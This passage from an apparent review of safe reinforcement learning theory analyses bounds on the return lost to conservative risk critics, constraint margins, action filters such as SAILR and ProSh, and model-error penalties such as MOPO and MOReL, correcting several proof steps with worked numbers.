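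In their appendix, Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that greatly increasing Δ would lower the bound but make the algorithm impractical, because hardly any action would pass the filter and the agent would stop acting. They therefore limit the number of draws to 100. They concede that this limit breaks the safety guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

The error comes from a step near the end of the proof that bounds the difference between two risk terms. Each term is at most B, and the proof concludes that their difference is at most 2B. This doesn't follow, because the terms can be negative. If B is 0.03, for example, the terms could be 0.03 and −0.5, which differ by 0.53, while 2B is only 0.06. When exaggeration makes B negative, the step fails even for two equal terms, because their difference is 0 and 2B is less than 0.

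*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) describes another way exaggeration can hold an agent back. A conservative critic often inflates or flattens the differences in risk between actions, which weakens the signal the policy learns from and can stall its improvement. In a simulated task where a car has to reach a goal among hazards, the mean squared error of the critic's gradients, compared with the true ones, was 1.95 for a conservative critic and 0.58 for an ordinary one. The effect on return was mixed, though, and the agent with the conservative critic earned more than the one with the ordinary critic on four of six tasks.

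### The sign in the constant K

The paper simplifies K by assuming that Δ is as large as Theorem 1 requires. It prints the result as

K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)²

Substituting the required Δ into the definition of K gives a different limit:

K ≤ (2 − χ) − 4√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)²

At the experiments' settings, the printed limit is about 5,601 and the reworked limit is about −5,598. The appendix supports the minus sign by stating that the third term is negative for any δ above 10⁻⁸ when γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05.

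Neither version gives a useful bound. With the plus sign, the bound is vacuous once the average multiplier divided by η exceeds 0.018. With the minus sign, the trained policy would again have to outperform the best policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that a suitable α can make the extra term small, but α doesn't appear in their printed limit on K.

K also depends on the budget in a misleading way. The proof's last simplification replaces 2χ with the 2 − χ that appears in the theorem. This is valid for budgets χ up to two thirds, but at χ = 0.03 it turns 0.06 into 1.97. It also reverses the effect of the budget, since 2χ falls as the budget tightens and 2 − χ rises. Learning did slow under stricter budgets in the paper's experiments, but the paper's theoretical explanation for this depends entirely on the replacement.

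### Reworking the multiplier term

A direct calculation gives a better version of the term. CSC's update follows the task advantage minus a multiple of the risk advantage. If the critic is exact, the return lost at update t is the sum of a part that training reduces and

λ_t · [P(failure under π*) − P(failure under π_t)]

where π* is the best policy within the true budget and π_t is the current policy. The learning rate doesn't appear here, so the division by η in Theorem 2 seems to be another slip. It makes the printed term too large when η is below 1 and too small when η is above 1. Bharadhwaj and colleagues justify applying the theorem to their actual algorithm by assuming a small η, which is where dividing by η inflates the term most.

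The bracket is at most χ because π* is within the budget and failure probabilities can't be negative. In the example with a multiplier of 50, the term is therefore at most 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 instead of 98.5.

A known safe policy also limits the multiplier. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove that at the optimum

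λ* ≤ (best return within the budget − return of the known policy)/slack

The slack is the amount by which the known policy stays below the budget. For the delivery agent with a 5% limit on danger visitation, the best return is 0.9. The long route earns 0.8 with no danger, so its slack is 0.05. The multiplier is therefore at most 0.1/0.05 = 2, and its exact value is also 2.

If the known policy never fails, its slack is the whole budget χ, so χλ* is at most the gap in return between that policy and the best one. Once λ has settled at λ*, the reworked term therefore guarantees a return at least as high as the known safe policy's, apart from the terms that shrink with training. The designers could also get that guaranteed return by deploying the safe policy itself.

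When the critic exaggerates risk, the bound on lost return increases by λ_t/(1 − γ) times the average exaggeration of the risk advantage along the path of the reference policy π*. With λ = 50 and γ = 0.99, an average exaggeration of one percentage point adds 50. False alarms also raise the bound for a danger penalty.

### A theorem for agents that know their risk

The proof of Theorem 2 also does not fully support its claim about the last policy. It bounds the average loss over all updates, then assumes that task return never falls between updates, which would make the last policy at least as good as the average. That assumption holds in the unconstrained theory, but an agent that is over its budget may have to give up return. For example, if the delivery agent starts on the short route and has a 5% budget, its return has to fall from 1.0 to 0.9. Ding and colleagues show that each update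 in their method improves only a weighted sum of the task return and the constrained quantity.

They therefore limit the average loss. They study an algorithm with the same basic structure as CSC but without a learned critic or an action filter. It knows the exact values of its policies, and some policy must stay strictly within the budget. Their result is

average of (V* − V_t) over T updates ≤ 7/((1 − γ)²√T)

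where V* is the return of the best policy that truly meets the constraint.

This bound goes to zero even when the constraint binds and λ stays positive, because λ is large only after the agent has been over budget for a period. While the agent is over budget, π* fails less often than the current policy, so the bracket in the reworked term is negative. Later, when the agent is under budget, the bracket can be positive, but λ is falling. Ding and colleagues use the rule for updating λ to prove that the average of λ_t times the bracket is at most 1/((1 − γ)√T).

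The guarantee becomes informative only after many updates. At γ = 0.99, the bound on lost return falls below the maximum return of 100 after 490,000 updates, and guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.1 per step takes 49 million. Adding up the terms in the proof without rounding lowers the first figure to about 161,000. At γ = 0.9, the rounded bound becomes informative after 4,900 updates.

The matching bound on failures is much weaker when the budget is small. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.03, the bound guarantees that the average failure probability exceeds the budget by at most one percentage point only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ updates. If the agent has to estimate its values from experience, the number of episodes needed to come within x of both targets grows as 1/x⁴, so halving the permitted error takes 16 times as many episodes.

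The bound also shrinks more slowly than the unconstrained one, as 1/√T instead of 1/T. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) largely removes this difference with a method that also rewards the policy for staying random. After about T updates, its error in both return and constraint violation is of order 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors.

These two results allow the agent to break its constraint while it learns, which CSC tries to prevent. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) proves that the agent explores safely throughout and that its last policy comes close to the best return. Compared with an earlier method that meets the constraint only on average, its method needs an additional O(1/x²) samples to come within x of the best return, which the paper attributes to safe exploration. *Safe Exploration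 via Policy Priors* also proves safety during learning and convergence to an optimal policy. Its agent learns probabilistic models of the dynamics and needs a cautious fallback policy from the start.

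## Bounding the cost of overestimated risk in a constraint or filter

The CSC theorem doesn't cover the return lost when the critic overestimates risk and rules out the best safe policy. If the critic still accepts some cautious policy, considering a mixture of the two policies gives a bound on that loss.

### Mixing the best safe policy with a cautious one

Let π* be the best policy whose true risk is within the budget χ, and suppose the critic predicts a risk r* for it that is above χ. Let π₀ be a cautious fallback with a predicted risk r₀ below χ. At the start of each episode, an agent could choose π₀ with probability p and π* otherwise, then follow its choice to the end. The predicted risk of this mixture is (1 − p)r* + p·r₀, which equals χ when

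p = (r* − χ)/(r* − r₀)

The critic accepts the mixture at this p, so the best policy it accepts earns at least as much as the mixture. The mixture earns less than π* only in the episodes that use the fallback. Therefore

η(π*) − η(best accepted policy) ≤ (r* − χ)/(r* − r₀) · [η(π*) − η(π₀)]

Suppose χ = 0.05, r* = 0.10 and r₀ = 0.02, and the two policies have task returns of 1.0 and 0.4. The mixture uses the fallback in 62.5% of episodes, and the loss is at most 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375. If the agent has no other policies to choose from, it loses exactly 0.375, so no smaller bound follows from these five numbers.

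The next table keeps everything fixed except the predicted risk of π*.

| Predicted risk of π* | Episodes that use the fallback | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.06 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.08 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| 0.15 | 77% | 0.46 |
| 0.35 | 91% | 0.55 |

The bound rises steeply at first, then levels off below 0.6 because the agent can always use the fallback. Overestimating the fallback's risk also raises the bound. If r₀ were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the loss could reach 0.5 at r* = 0.10.

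As with the bound for danger penalties, we can replace π* with any policy, such as a controller with a good safety record, and any shortfall in training adds to the bound.

### What the mixture requires

The critic's prediction for the mixture has to be the average of its predictions for the two policies. This is true if the prediction is an expected total cost in one fixed model of the environment. It may be false for a critic like the one in CSC, whose overestimate depends on how often the current policy takes each action.

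The agent also has to remember which policy it chose. If it chose again at every step, it could follow a path that neither policy would take. For example, if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, switching between them could steer the agent into it. Liu and colleagues use a standard result that removes the need for memory. For any such mixture, some policy that depends only on the current state and time step has the same expected return and cost. This policy takes each action with the same probability as the mixture would, given that the mixture has reached that state at that time step. Those probabilities depend on the dynamics, so a policy that matches the mixture in a learned model may not match it in the real environment.

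Finally, the budget has to limit the average risk over all episodes. In the example, the agent follows π* in 37.5% of episodes, each with a predicted risk of 10%. If the designers require every episode to start with a predicted risk of at most 5%, the mixture isn't allowed and the agent may lose the full 0.6.

### Tightening the constraint on purpose

Some algorithms add a safety margin u to the constraint, so that a policy's risk has to be at most χ − u. This has the same effect as a critic that overestimates every policy's risk by u. Liu and colleagues bound the loss with the same kind of mixture, in which the fallback has a weight of u/(χ − r₀):

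loss from tightening ≤ u/(χ − r₀) · [η(π*) − η(π₀)]

Here r₀ is the fallback's true risk, and u can be at most χ − r₀. With the numbers above, a margin of 0.01 reduces return by at most a third of 0.6, or 0.2. The table gives only 0.15 for an overestimate of 0.01 because the critic there overestimates the risk of π* alone, while a margin also raises the fallback's estimated risk. An overestimate that is equal everywhere cancels out under a danger penalty but not under a constraint, because the constraint's budget stays fixed.

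The bound requires a strictly safe policy because the formula uses that policy's slack, χ − r₀. A policy with no slack can't be used, since any positive margin excludes it. To keep the loss under 0.05 in the example, the margin has to be less than 0.0025. With half the slack, it would have to be less than 0.00125. The ratio of the return gap to the slack also limits the multiplier in Ding and colleagues' analysis.

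Liu and colleagues shrink the margin as the agent gathers data, roughly in proportion to 1/√k after k episodes. Their algorithm needs the expected cost of a strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. In return, it allows some violations early on, but their total stays below a constant however long training lasts. The leading term of its regret bound is inversely proportional to the slack.

The constants are very large. In a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 0.03, the prescribed margin at 95% confidence falls to half the slack only after about 2 × 10¹⁴ episodes. Until the margin is smaller than the slack, the theory doesn't guarantee that any policy meets the tightened constraint.

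### When no policy passes

If the critic's risk estimate exceeds χ even for the fallback, p exceeds 1 and the mixing argument fails. The agent still has to act, even though there may be no policy with an estimated risk of χ or less.

Liu and colleagues handle this case in a second algorithm, which starts with a known strictly safe policy. While the algorithm estimates that this policy is too risky, it runs the policy anyway, because the policy's known safety is better evidence than the estimate. Each such episode loses the full gap in return, 0.6 in the example, but it also supplies data about the states that the fallback visits, so the fallback's estimated risk falls. Once that estimate is below the midpoint between the fallback's true risk and the budget, the algorithm can choose any policy whose estimated risk is within the budget. The number of episodes before this happens is bounded,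 and the bound grows as one over the square of the slack when the slack is small.

The midpoint, 0.035 in the example, leaves at least half of the slack for mixing. With r₀ = 0.035 and r* = 0.10, the mixture uses the fallback in 77% of episodes and the loss is at most 0.46. Liu and colleagues offset this loss by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain actions, large enough that the mixture's estimated return is at least the true return of π*. The return lost to caution then becomes return lost to exploration, which falls as data accumulate.

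This works because the overestimate comes from uncertainty and disappears when the uncertainty does. If a critic's training builds in a fixed overestimate, more data may not reduce it, and an agent that starts with the fallback may never stop using it.

### Why rejecting actions one at a time breaks the bound

A filter that checks each action against a threshold, instead of limiting the policy's average risk, can exclude the mixture. Suppose the critic assigns the first action of π* a risk of 0.10 and the filter's threshold is 0.05. The filter rejects that action in every episode, so the agent must use the fallback. It loses 0.6, which is more than the mixing bound of 0.375, so the bound does not hold for this agent.

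Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, give a similar example with a cost budget of 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. A filter that evaluates each action separately blocks the riskier one and so excludes this policy.

The return can even fall below the fallback's. The fallback's average risk of 2% might come entirely from a difficult state that it reaches in a tenth of episodes, where its risk is 20%. The fallback passes the check at the start of the episode, but in the difficult state the filter may reject every action. The return then depends on what the system does when no action passes. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that hard filters can become too conservative or leave no permitted action, and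 calls for better ways to quantify their effect on optimality.

*ProSh* avoids the problem by making the remaining risk budget part of the state. The agent assigns each action a budget at least as large as the critic's estimate of the lowest risk achievable after that action. The average of these budgets can't exceed the remaining budget. If the agent proposes too much risk, the filter mixes in the safest action just often enough to meet the limit. Apart from discounting, the probability of the safest action is the same fraction p, with the remaining budget in place of χ. An agent can therefore reach the difficult state with a budget of 20% and carry on. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that this restriction doesn't exclude the best permitted policy when the environment is deterministic.

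### Comparing each action with a backup policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, keep a filter that judges single actions but change what it measures. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy μ and an estimate Q(s, a) of the probability of failure if the agent takes action a and μ then takes over. The filter overrides an action when

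Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > m

where Q(s, μ) is the estimated risk of letting μ act immediately and m is a threshold. In the difficult state, where even the backup has a 20% risk, this rule still allows any action that is about as safe as the backup's. If the critic exaggerates the risk of every action in a state by the same amount, the difference doesn't change.

During training, the backup takes control after an override, but the learning algorithm treats the override as the end of the episode, with a final reward of −1. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. After training, the policy runs without the filter.

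To state the bound, let T be the step on which the filter would first override a policy π, and let ω(π) be the average of γᵀ, counting episodes without an override as zero. An override at the very start counts as 1, and one after 100 steps counts as 0.37 at γ = 0.99. If training gets within δ of the best possible total return in the modified problem, then for any policy π

loss in total discounted return relative to π ≤ 2ω(π)/(1 − γ) + δ

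Per step, this is 2ω(π) + (1 − γ)δ.

The proof follows the one for danger penalties. In the modified problem, π loses at most all its later rewards plus the final penalty of 1, discounted from the step of the override. Without rounding, the factor on ω(π) is 2 − γ per step, or 1.01 at γ = 0.99, so the printed bound is almost twice as large as necessary.

An override can raise this bound much more than a danger penalty does. Suppose a safe policy has to cross a road on steps 10 to 14 of a long episode, and the filter would override the crossing. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the policy's lost return is about 0.91 per step, even with the smaller factor. A danger penalty with λ = 1 on those five steps would give a bound of about 0.04. The bounds differ because an override ends the training episode, whereas the agent can continue after a penalty.

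The backup policy can also serve as the reference. If it is deterministic, it never triggers an override, because its risk relative to itself is zero. Apart from training error, the trained agent therefore earns at least as much return as the backup, and its loss relative to π* is at most the difference in return between π* and the backup.

### What the intervention bound assumes

The bound on return needs only rewards between 0 and 1. Wagener and colleagues make further assumptions for the accompanying bound on risk:

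- Failure is permanent, and the agent earns nothing afterwards.
- The backup policy is safe from the starting states, though not necessarily from every state.
- The critic's estimates are consistent from one step to the next. An action's predicted risk plus a tolerance σ must be at least γ times the average predicted risk in the next state, assuming the backup takes over there.

The trained policy's discounted failure probability is then at most the backup's predicted risk at the start, plus (σ + m)/(1 − γ), plus δ. At γ = 0.99, a threshold of m = 0.001 adds 0.1 to this bound, and a critic with errors of up to 0.001 can add another 0.2. Lowering m tightens the bound, but the filter then overrides more actions and ω(π) may rise.

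The filter must also accept at least one action in every state, which it does whenever m is zero or more. If it rejected every action in some state, the agent might still go there because the reward along the way outweighs the final penalty. Wagener and colleagues suspect this happened with a simple height-based rule for a simulated running robot, which had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe without the filter.

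Among filters with m = 0 that satisfy the consistency condition with σ = 0 and predict the lowest achievable risk at the start, the least restrictive one provably uses the true risk values of the safest possible policy. A critic that deliberately exaggerates risk can never leave the agent more room to explore than this filter does, and it can leave less.

### A filter that rejects only unsafe actions

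The theorem of Oh and colleagues, that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the return an agent can eventually reach, requires failure to be impossible and not just unlikely. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the viability kernel, which serves as the safe set. The theorem's "perfect" filter has two properties:

1. Whatever action the agent proposes, the filter outputs a safe one.
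2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

A filter with the second property is called "permissive" here. Together, the two properties mean that the filter can output every safe action in each state and no unsafe ones. Choosing the best proposal and then filtering it is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action. Oh and colleagues show that the filtered problem and the safety-constrained problem consequently have the same Bellman equation, which defines the optimal value of each state, and so have the same optimal values. If training produces a policy whose return is within δ of the best in the filtered environment, that policy, run through the same filter, has a return within δ of the best safe policy's. The exaggeration term in the loss is therefore zero, and only the training shortfall remains.

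The theorem also assumes that training episodes start inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics and the filter don't change. Unlike a SAILR policy, the trained policy has to keep using its filter.

Judging actions separately does no harm here because the risk budget is zero. A policy with no chance of failure can never take a risky action, so there is no risk to average across episodes. With a positive budget, the best permitted policy may need actions that a perfect filter would reject, and the theorem doesn't bound the return lost by rejecting them. It also doesn't cover environments where every action carries some small risk, such as a robot exposed to random forces of unlimited size, because the safe set may then be empty.

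### Whether a learned critic can be permissive enough

A learned conservative critic is very unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. It would have to accept every safe action, but its training, by design, makes some safe actions look dangerous. It would also have to reject every action with any risk, but no finite amount of data can distinguish zero risk from a risk of one in a billion.

Oh and colleagues test two approximate filters on simulated cars. One uses a learned safety value, and it reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car stops safely. It had no violations, but it needs a simulator. It guarantees safety but doesn't guarantee that every safe action is accepted, because it can reject one whenever this particular fallback fails to stop in time.

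However, a filter can reject some safe actions and still preserve return, as long as it accepts all the actions of one best safe policy, because the agent can then learn that policy. The filter may wrongly reject thousands of useless actions without reducing return, but it can lose all the return by rejecting a single action that is the only way to reach the goal. The critic's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the loss.

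The override measure ω gives a better bound. Suppose the agent trains and runs with a fixed filter, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent could follow a safe policy π until the first override and, at worst, earn nothing afterwards. So if training finds the best policy in the filtered environment, the loss per step relative to π is at most ω(π). Since ω(π) can't exceed the share of episodes with an override, designers can test it like an alarm rate. If π runs through the fixed filter for 300 independent episodes without an override, then with 95% confidence the loss per step relative to π is below 0.01 plus any training shortfall, however conservative the filter is about other behavior.

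### Letting the safe region grow

A filter can also be too strict because it measures safety using a poor backup policy. Suppose a car's backup policy brakes gently and needs 80 meters to stop, although hard braking would need only 40. The filter then makes the car slow down too early, even if its risk estimates for that backup policy are exact.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this kind of conservatism by improving the policy and its safe region together. Their theory covers deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. Each round has three steps:

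1. Compute the current policy's return from every state.
2. Find the region from which the current policy never violates the constraint.
3. Inside the region, choose actions that raise the return without leaving it. Outside, choose actions that reduce the predicted violations.

The region never shrinks between rounds, and the return inside it never falls. Both converge to their optimum, which for the region is the viability kernel. In the car example, the policy learns to brake harder outside the current region, so the region expands toward the wall and the car can drive fast for longer.

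Yang and colleagues' claim that optimal performance requires the largest region is true if the policy has to be optimal from every state that can be kept safe. From a particular starting state, a smaller region does not reduce the achievable return if the best safe path lies inside it, and neither does a filter that accepts every action on that path.

The guarantee requires calculating the region and the return exactly. The error in the function that defines the region is then multiplied by at most γ each round, so at γ = 0.99 a tenfold reduction takes at most 230 rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover a learned critic that keeps overestimating risk. Such a critic may keep rejecting states near the edge of the region, so the agent never learns that they are safe.

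## Allowing for dynamics that are unknown or badly modeled

The guarantees covered so far differ in how much they assume about the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. The λε bound assumes nothing about the dynamics, but it requires a value for ε, and a value that comes from a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator.

| Guarantee | What it assumes about the dynamics |
|---|---|
| Danger penalty, bounded by λε or by λ times an alarm rate | Nothing, if the visits or alarms come from runs in the real environment |
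| Failure penalty above a finite threshold | Deterministic dynamics and a limit on the time between losing control and failing |
| Filter that rejects only unsafe actions | Fixed dynamics, known well enough to tell which actions are certainly safe |
| Policy planned in a learned simulator | A limit on the simulator's errors |
| Agent that can ask an advisor | A finite list of possible environments that includes the real one |

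### A danger zone needs a sparsely connected world

Lipton and colleagues call a state dangerous if some sequence of fewer than k transitions leads from it to a catastrophe. They point out that every state would be dangerous if any state could follow any other, but that the physical world doesn't allow this. For example, a parked car can't be under water a second later.

Software is often like that, since an agent with administrator rights can delete a database from almost any state with one command. Under the definition above, every policy then has a danger visitation of about 1, so the bound λε is about λ, which is vacuous when λ ≥ 1. As with any unavoidable danger, the penalties cancel out unless the agent can end the episode early. When they cancel, the agent loses almost no task return, but the penalties also don't discourage it from deleting the database.

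For random dynamics, Lipton and colleagues measure distance by the average time to reach the catastrophe. This helps when the danger comes from chance. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe whatever the agent does, the average time is 1,000 steps, far outside a short fear radius. But it doesn't help when the agent can choose a command that always causes the catastrophe, because the distance is then one step.

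A learned danger model doesn't solve the problem either. It predicts what has tended to happen rather than what could happen, and the state just before a fatal command may look like any other. If dangerous and safe states are indistinguishable and each makes up half of every training batch, the model's best output is 0.5 everywhere. The penalty then again deters nothing, and the alarm-rate bound is λ/2 even though the actual loss is zero.

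Penalizing commands instead of states avoids this. The λε bound still holds, because a penalty on actions also changes only the rewards, but ε is now the share of steps on which the reference policy issues a penalized command. If a good policy issues such commands on 0.2% of its steps, the bound at λ = 1 is 0.002.

### The simulation lemma

Designers often train agents in a simulator because mistakes in the real world would do too much damage. The simulation lemma limits the difference between a policy's return in a model and its return in reality. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved the original version, which requires every transition probability to be very accurate. With 10 states, 100 steps and a permitted error of 0.1 in average return, each probability has to be right to within about 10⁻⁸, apart from a constant factor. This version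 was enough to show that the experience an agent needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Later versions measure the error in the whole distribution of the next state. Let t be the largest total variation distance between the model's distribution and the real one, for any state and action. Suppose the model has the right rewards, all between 0 and 1, and let D be the largest difference between a policy's total discounted return in the model and in reality, from any starting state. Then:

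1. On the first step, the model puts at most a probability of t on the wrong next states. Total returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the expected future return by at most t/(1 − γ).
2. From the next state onward, the two returns differ by at most D.
3. Both differences arrive one step later, so D ≤ γt/(1 − γ) + γD.

Solving for D and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the lemma for average return:

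error in average return ≤ γt/(1 − γ)

If the model's rewards are also wrong by up to some amount, that amount adds to the bound. With a transition error of 1% and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99, so the model's estimate could be wrong by almost the maximum possible return. Some papers state t as an L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, so they would report this 1% as 0.02.

A danger penalty widens the range of rewards from 1 to 1 + λ, and the possible error in penalized return grows in about the same proportion. At λ = 40, the bound is about 41.

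An agent that plans in the model can lose up to twice the error, because the model may underestimate the return of the best policy and overestimate that of the policy the agent picks. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows with a one-step example that the factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. Two actions have true rewards of 0.2 and 0, and the model assigns both a reward of 0.1. Each estimate is off by 0.1, but an agent that breaks the tie in favor of the second action loses 0.2.

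### Why the lemma describes a worst case

The recursion in step 3 counts some errors more than once. It lets the model go wrong by another 1% on every step, even in runs that have already gone wrong, and after 100 steps it has misplaced more than all the probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the probability that the model and reality still agree. After 100 steps with a 1% error, at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of it remains. Their bound, with exact rewards and as an average per step, is

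error in average return ≤ γt/(1 − γ + γt)

| γ | Transition error t | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 4.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 9.99 | 0.91 |

Lobel and Parr use a pair of environments to prove that no smaller bound follows from γ and t alone. In one, the agent earns 1 on every step forever. In the other, each step also carries a probability t of falling into a state that earns nothing and has no exit. A simulator that leaves out a 1% risk of permanent failure is therefore exactly the worst case. This makes the common objection to worst-case bounds, that real errors are milder, hard to justify for an irreversible catastrophe.

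The same limit applies to danger visitation, which is an average of ones and zeros just as return is an average of rewards. A reference policy that never enters the danger zone in such a simulator could in reality spend about half its discounted steps there. The simulated value of λε would then be 0, when the correct value is about λ/2.

Errors the agent can recover from matter much less. If the real total return from any two states differs by at most B, then B replaces 1/(1 − γ) in step 1, and the error in average return is at most γtB. For example, if a delivery robot loses at most 5 steps' worth of reward by taking a wrong turn, a 1% transition error at γ = 0.99 changes its average return by at most 0.05.

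Total variation is also a poor measure for machines that move smoothly. A deterministic model that is always wrong by a millimeter has a total variation error of 100%, because the predicted state never exactly matches the real one. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures distance instead. Let x be the largest error in the predicted next state. Per step, and with exact rewards, the bound becomes

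error in average return ≤ γ · L_r · (1 + L_π) · x / (1 − γ · L_f · (1 + L_π))

L_r, L_π and L_f limit how strongly the reward, the policy's action and the next state can respond to a small change in their inputs. With γ = 0.99, L_r = 1, L_π = 0.1 and L_f = 0.8, the average return is off by at most 8.5 times x. The bound holds only when its denominator is positive. If L_f rises to 1, which allows dynamics that don't shrink small differences, the bound already fails at L_π = 0.1. The bound is also of little use at the edge of a cliff, where L_f is very large because a millimeter can separate a safe state from a fall.

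The simulation lemma also uses the model's largest error anywhere, even in states the agent never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that uses the average error on the training data and adds a term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected the data. Designers can measure that average error directly, but the added term grows as training changes the policy.

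Another option is to predict the final score directly instead of simulating the steps that lead to it. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares these two ways of choosing among candidate actions for agents that do machine-learning work. Simulating H steps with an error of t per step and then scoring the result can misjudge an action by up to min(1, Ht), plus the error in scoring. At t = 1%, this bound is vacuous from 100 steps onward. If a model instead predicts the final score with an error of at most w, the loss is at most 2w, regardless of the number of steps. This second bound doesn't depend on the dynamics, but someone still has to establish w, and rare catastrophes provide few examples to establish it from.

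### Penalizing the model's uncertainty

Yu and colleagues derive the penalty for model error in MOPO, their offline method, from an exact equation. A policy's total return in the model minus its real total return equals γ times a discounted sum along the policy's path in the model. Each term is the difference in expected real value between the model's next state and the true next state. Errors in states the policy never visits in the model therefore don't add to the difference in return, and neither do errors that confuse states of equal value.

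The real values are unknown, so Yu and colleagues replace each difference with an upper limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is u/(1 − γ), where u is an upper limit on the total variation error for that state and action. The penalty on each step is then γu/(1 − γ), or 99u at γ = 0.99. If ū is the average of u along the path of any policy π in the model, the trained policy's loss per step relative to π is at most

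2γū/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198ū, which is vacuous once ū exceeds about 0.5%. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires the model's error along the reference path to average no more than 0.05%.

Yu and colleagues don't have a proven upper limit u for neural networks. Instead, they train several models and use the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and they choose the penalty's size by hand, so the theorem doesn't cover the agents in their experiments. They also offer a limit based on distance, as in the bound for smooth machines, but prefer total variation because the smoothness assumption is generally impossible to verify.

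If designers add an exact danger penalty in a learned model, the agent may earn less than a policy that never enters the danger zone, which can't happen in the real environment. The danger penalty makes real values span a range 1 + λ times as wide, so the uncertainty penalty has to grow by about the same factor. The loss relative to π is then at most about

λε(π) + 2(1 + λ)γū/(1 − γ)

If the reference policy has no danger visits and the average model error is only 0.01%, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.04 when λ = 1 and 0.81 when λ = 40. Someone who trains in a learned model therefore has a reason to keep λ small that they wouldn't have if they trained in the real environment.

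### Stopping where the data run out

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the graded penalty with a hard boundary. A state-action pair counts as known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise. In training, an unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which has no exit and gives the lowest possible reward.

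Kearns and Singh had used a similar construction for the opposite purpose. Their algorithm also merges everything unknown into one state without an exit, but during exploration it rewards the agent for reaching that state.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the MOReL bound on the loss per step is

δ + 2D₀ + 2γα/(1 − γ) + E[γᵀ]

Here δ is the planning shortfall, D₀ is the error in the distribution of starting states, and T is the step on which the best policy first takes an unknown action. The last term is like the override measure ω in SAILR's bound, but for unknown actions instead of overrides. More data can shrink D₀ and α, but the last term remains if the data never cover what the best policy does.

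With α = 1%, the third term is 1.98, so the bound is vacuous even if the best policy never leaves the known region. Replacing the simulation lemma in the proof with Lobel and Parr's bound lowers the term to 0.995.

MOPO and MOReL can give very different bounds on lost return for the same model. Suppose the best policy has to pass through five steps, starting at step 10, where the model is 1% wrong, and the model is exact everywhere else. At γ = 0.99, the MOPO bound is about 0.09. If MOReL treats those steps as unknown, its bound is about 0.90, because halting, like an override, loses all later reward. If it treats them as known, α is 1% and the bound is 1.98. MOReL does better when the designers can separate good predictions from bad ones but can't estimate the size of each error.

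Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can avoid the loss from missing data in the worst case. They describe their upper and lower bounds as matching up to a logarithmic factor. With constants included, the upper bound is 8·ln(1/(1 − γ)) times the lower one, or about 37 times at γ = 0.99. So how the loss depends on missing data is settled, but a value calculated from the upper bound may still be far too large.

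Newer bounds mostly rearrange these terms. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a graded penalty in the known region and a term for the probability of ever leaving it. That would suit the five-step crossing if the known region includes it. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* bases its penalty on how sparse the data are near an action, and its bound keeps a separate term for model error that the penalty can't remove. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to change how the simulator learns rather than keep looking for a sharper analysis.

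### Hidden state and changing environments

Kearns and Singh warn that their results assume the agent observes the full state. The λε bound doesn't need this assumption, because its proof also works for policies that choose actions based on a history of observations, as long as the penalty is the same function of events for every policy. But the reference policy has to be one that the agent could follow. A human driver who can see ice on the road may get a higher return than any policy available to an agent whose camera can't detect it. The loss relative to that driver then includes the value of the missing information, which λε doesn't cover.

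If the environment changes, ε has to be measured again. A policy's danger visitation before the change serves as an estimate of its visitation afterward, much as a simulator's would, so Lobel and Parr's bound applies. If the transition probabilities change by 0.1%, the danger visitation at γ = 0.99 could shift by about 0.09. At λ = 1, a bound of 0.02 computed from old logs would then rise to about 0.11.

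### Replacing knowledge of the dynamics with an advisor

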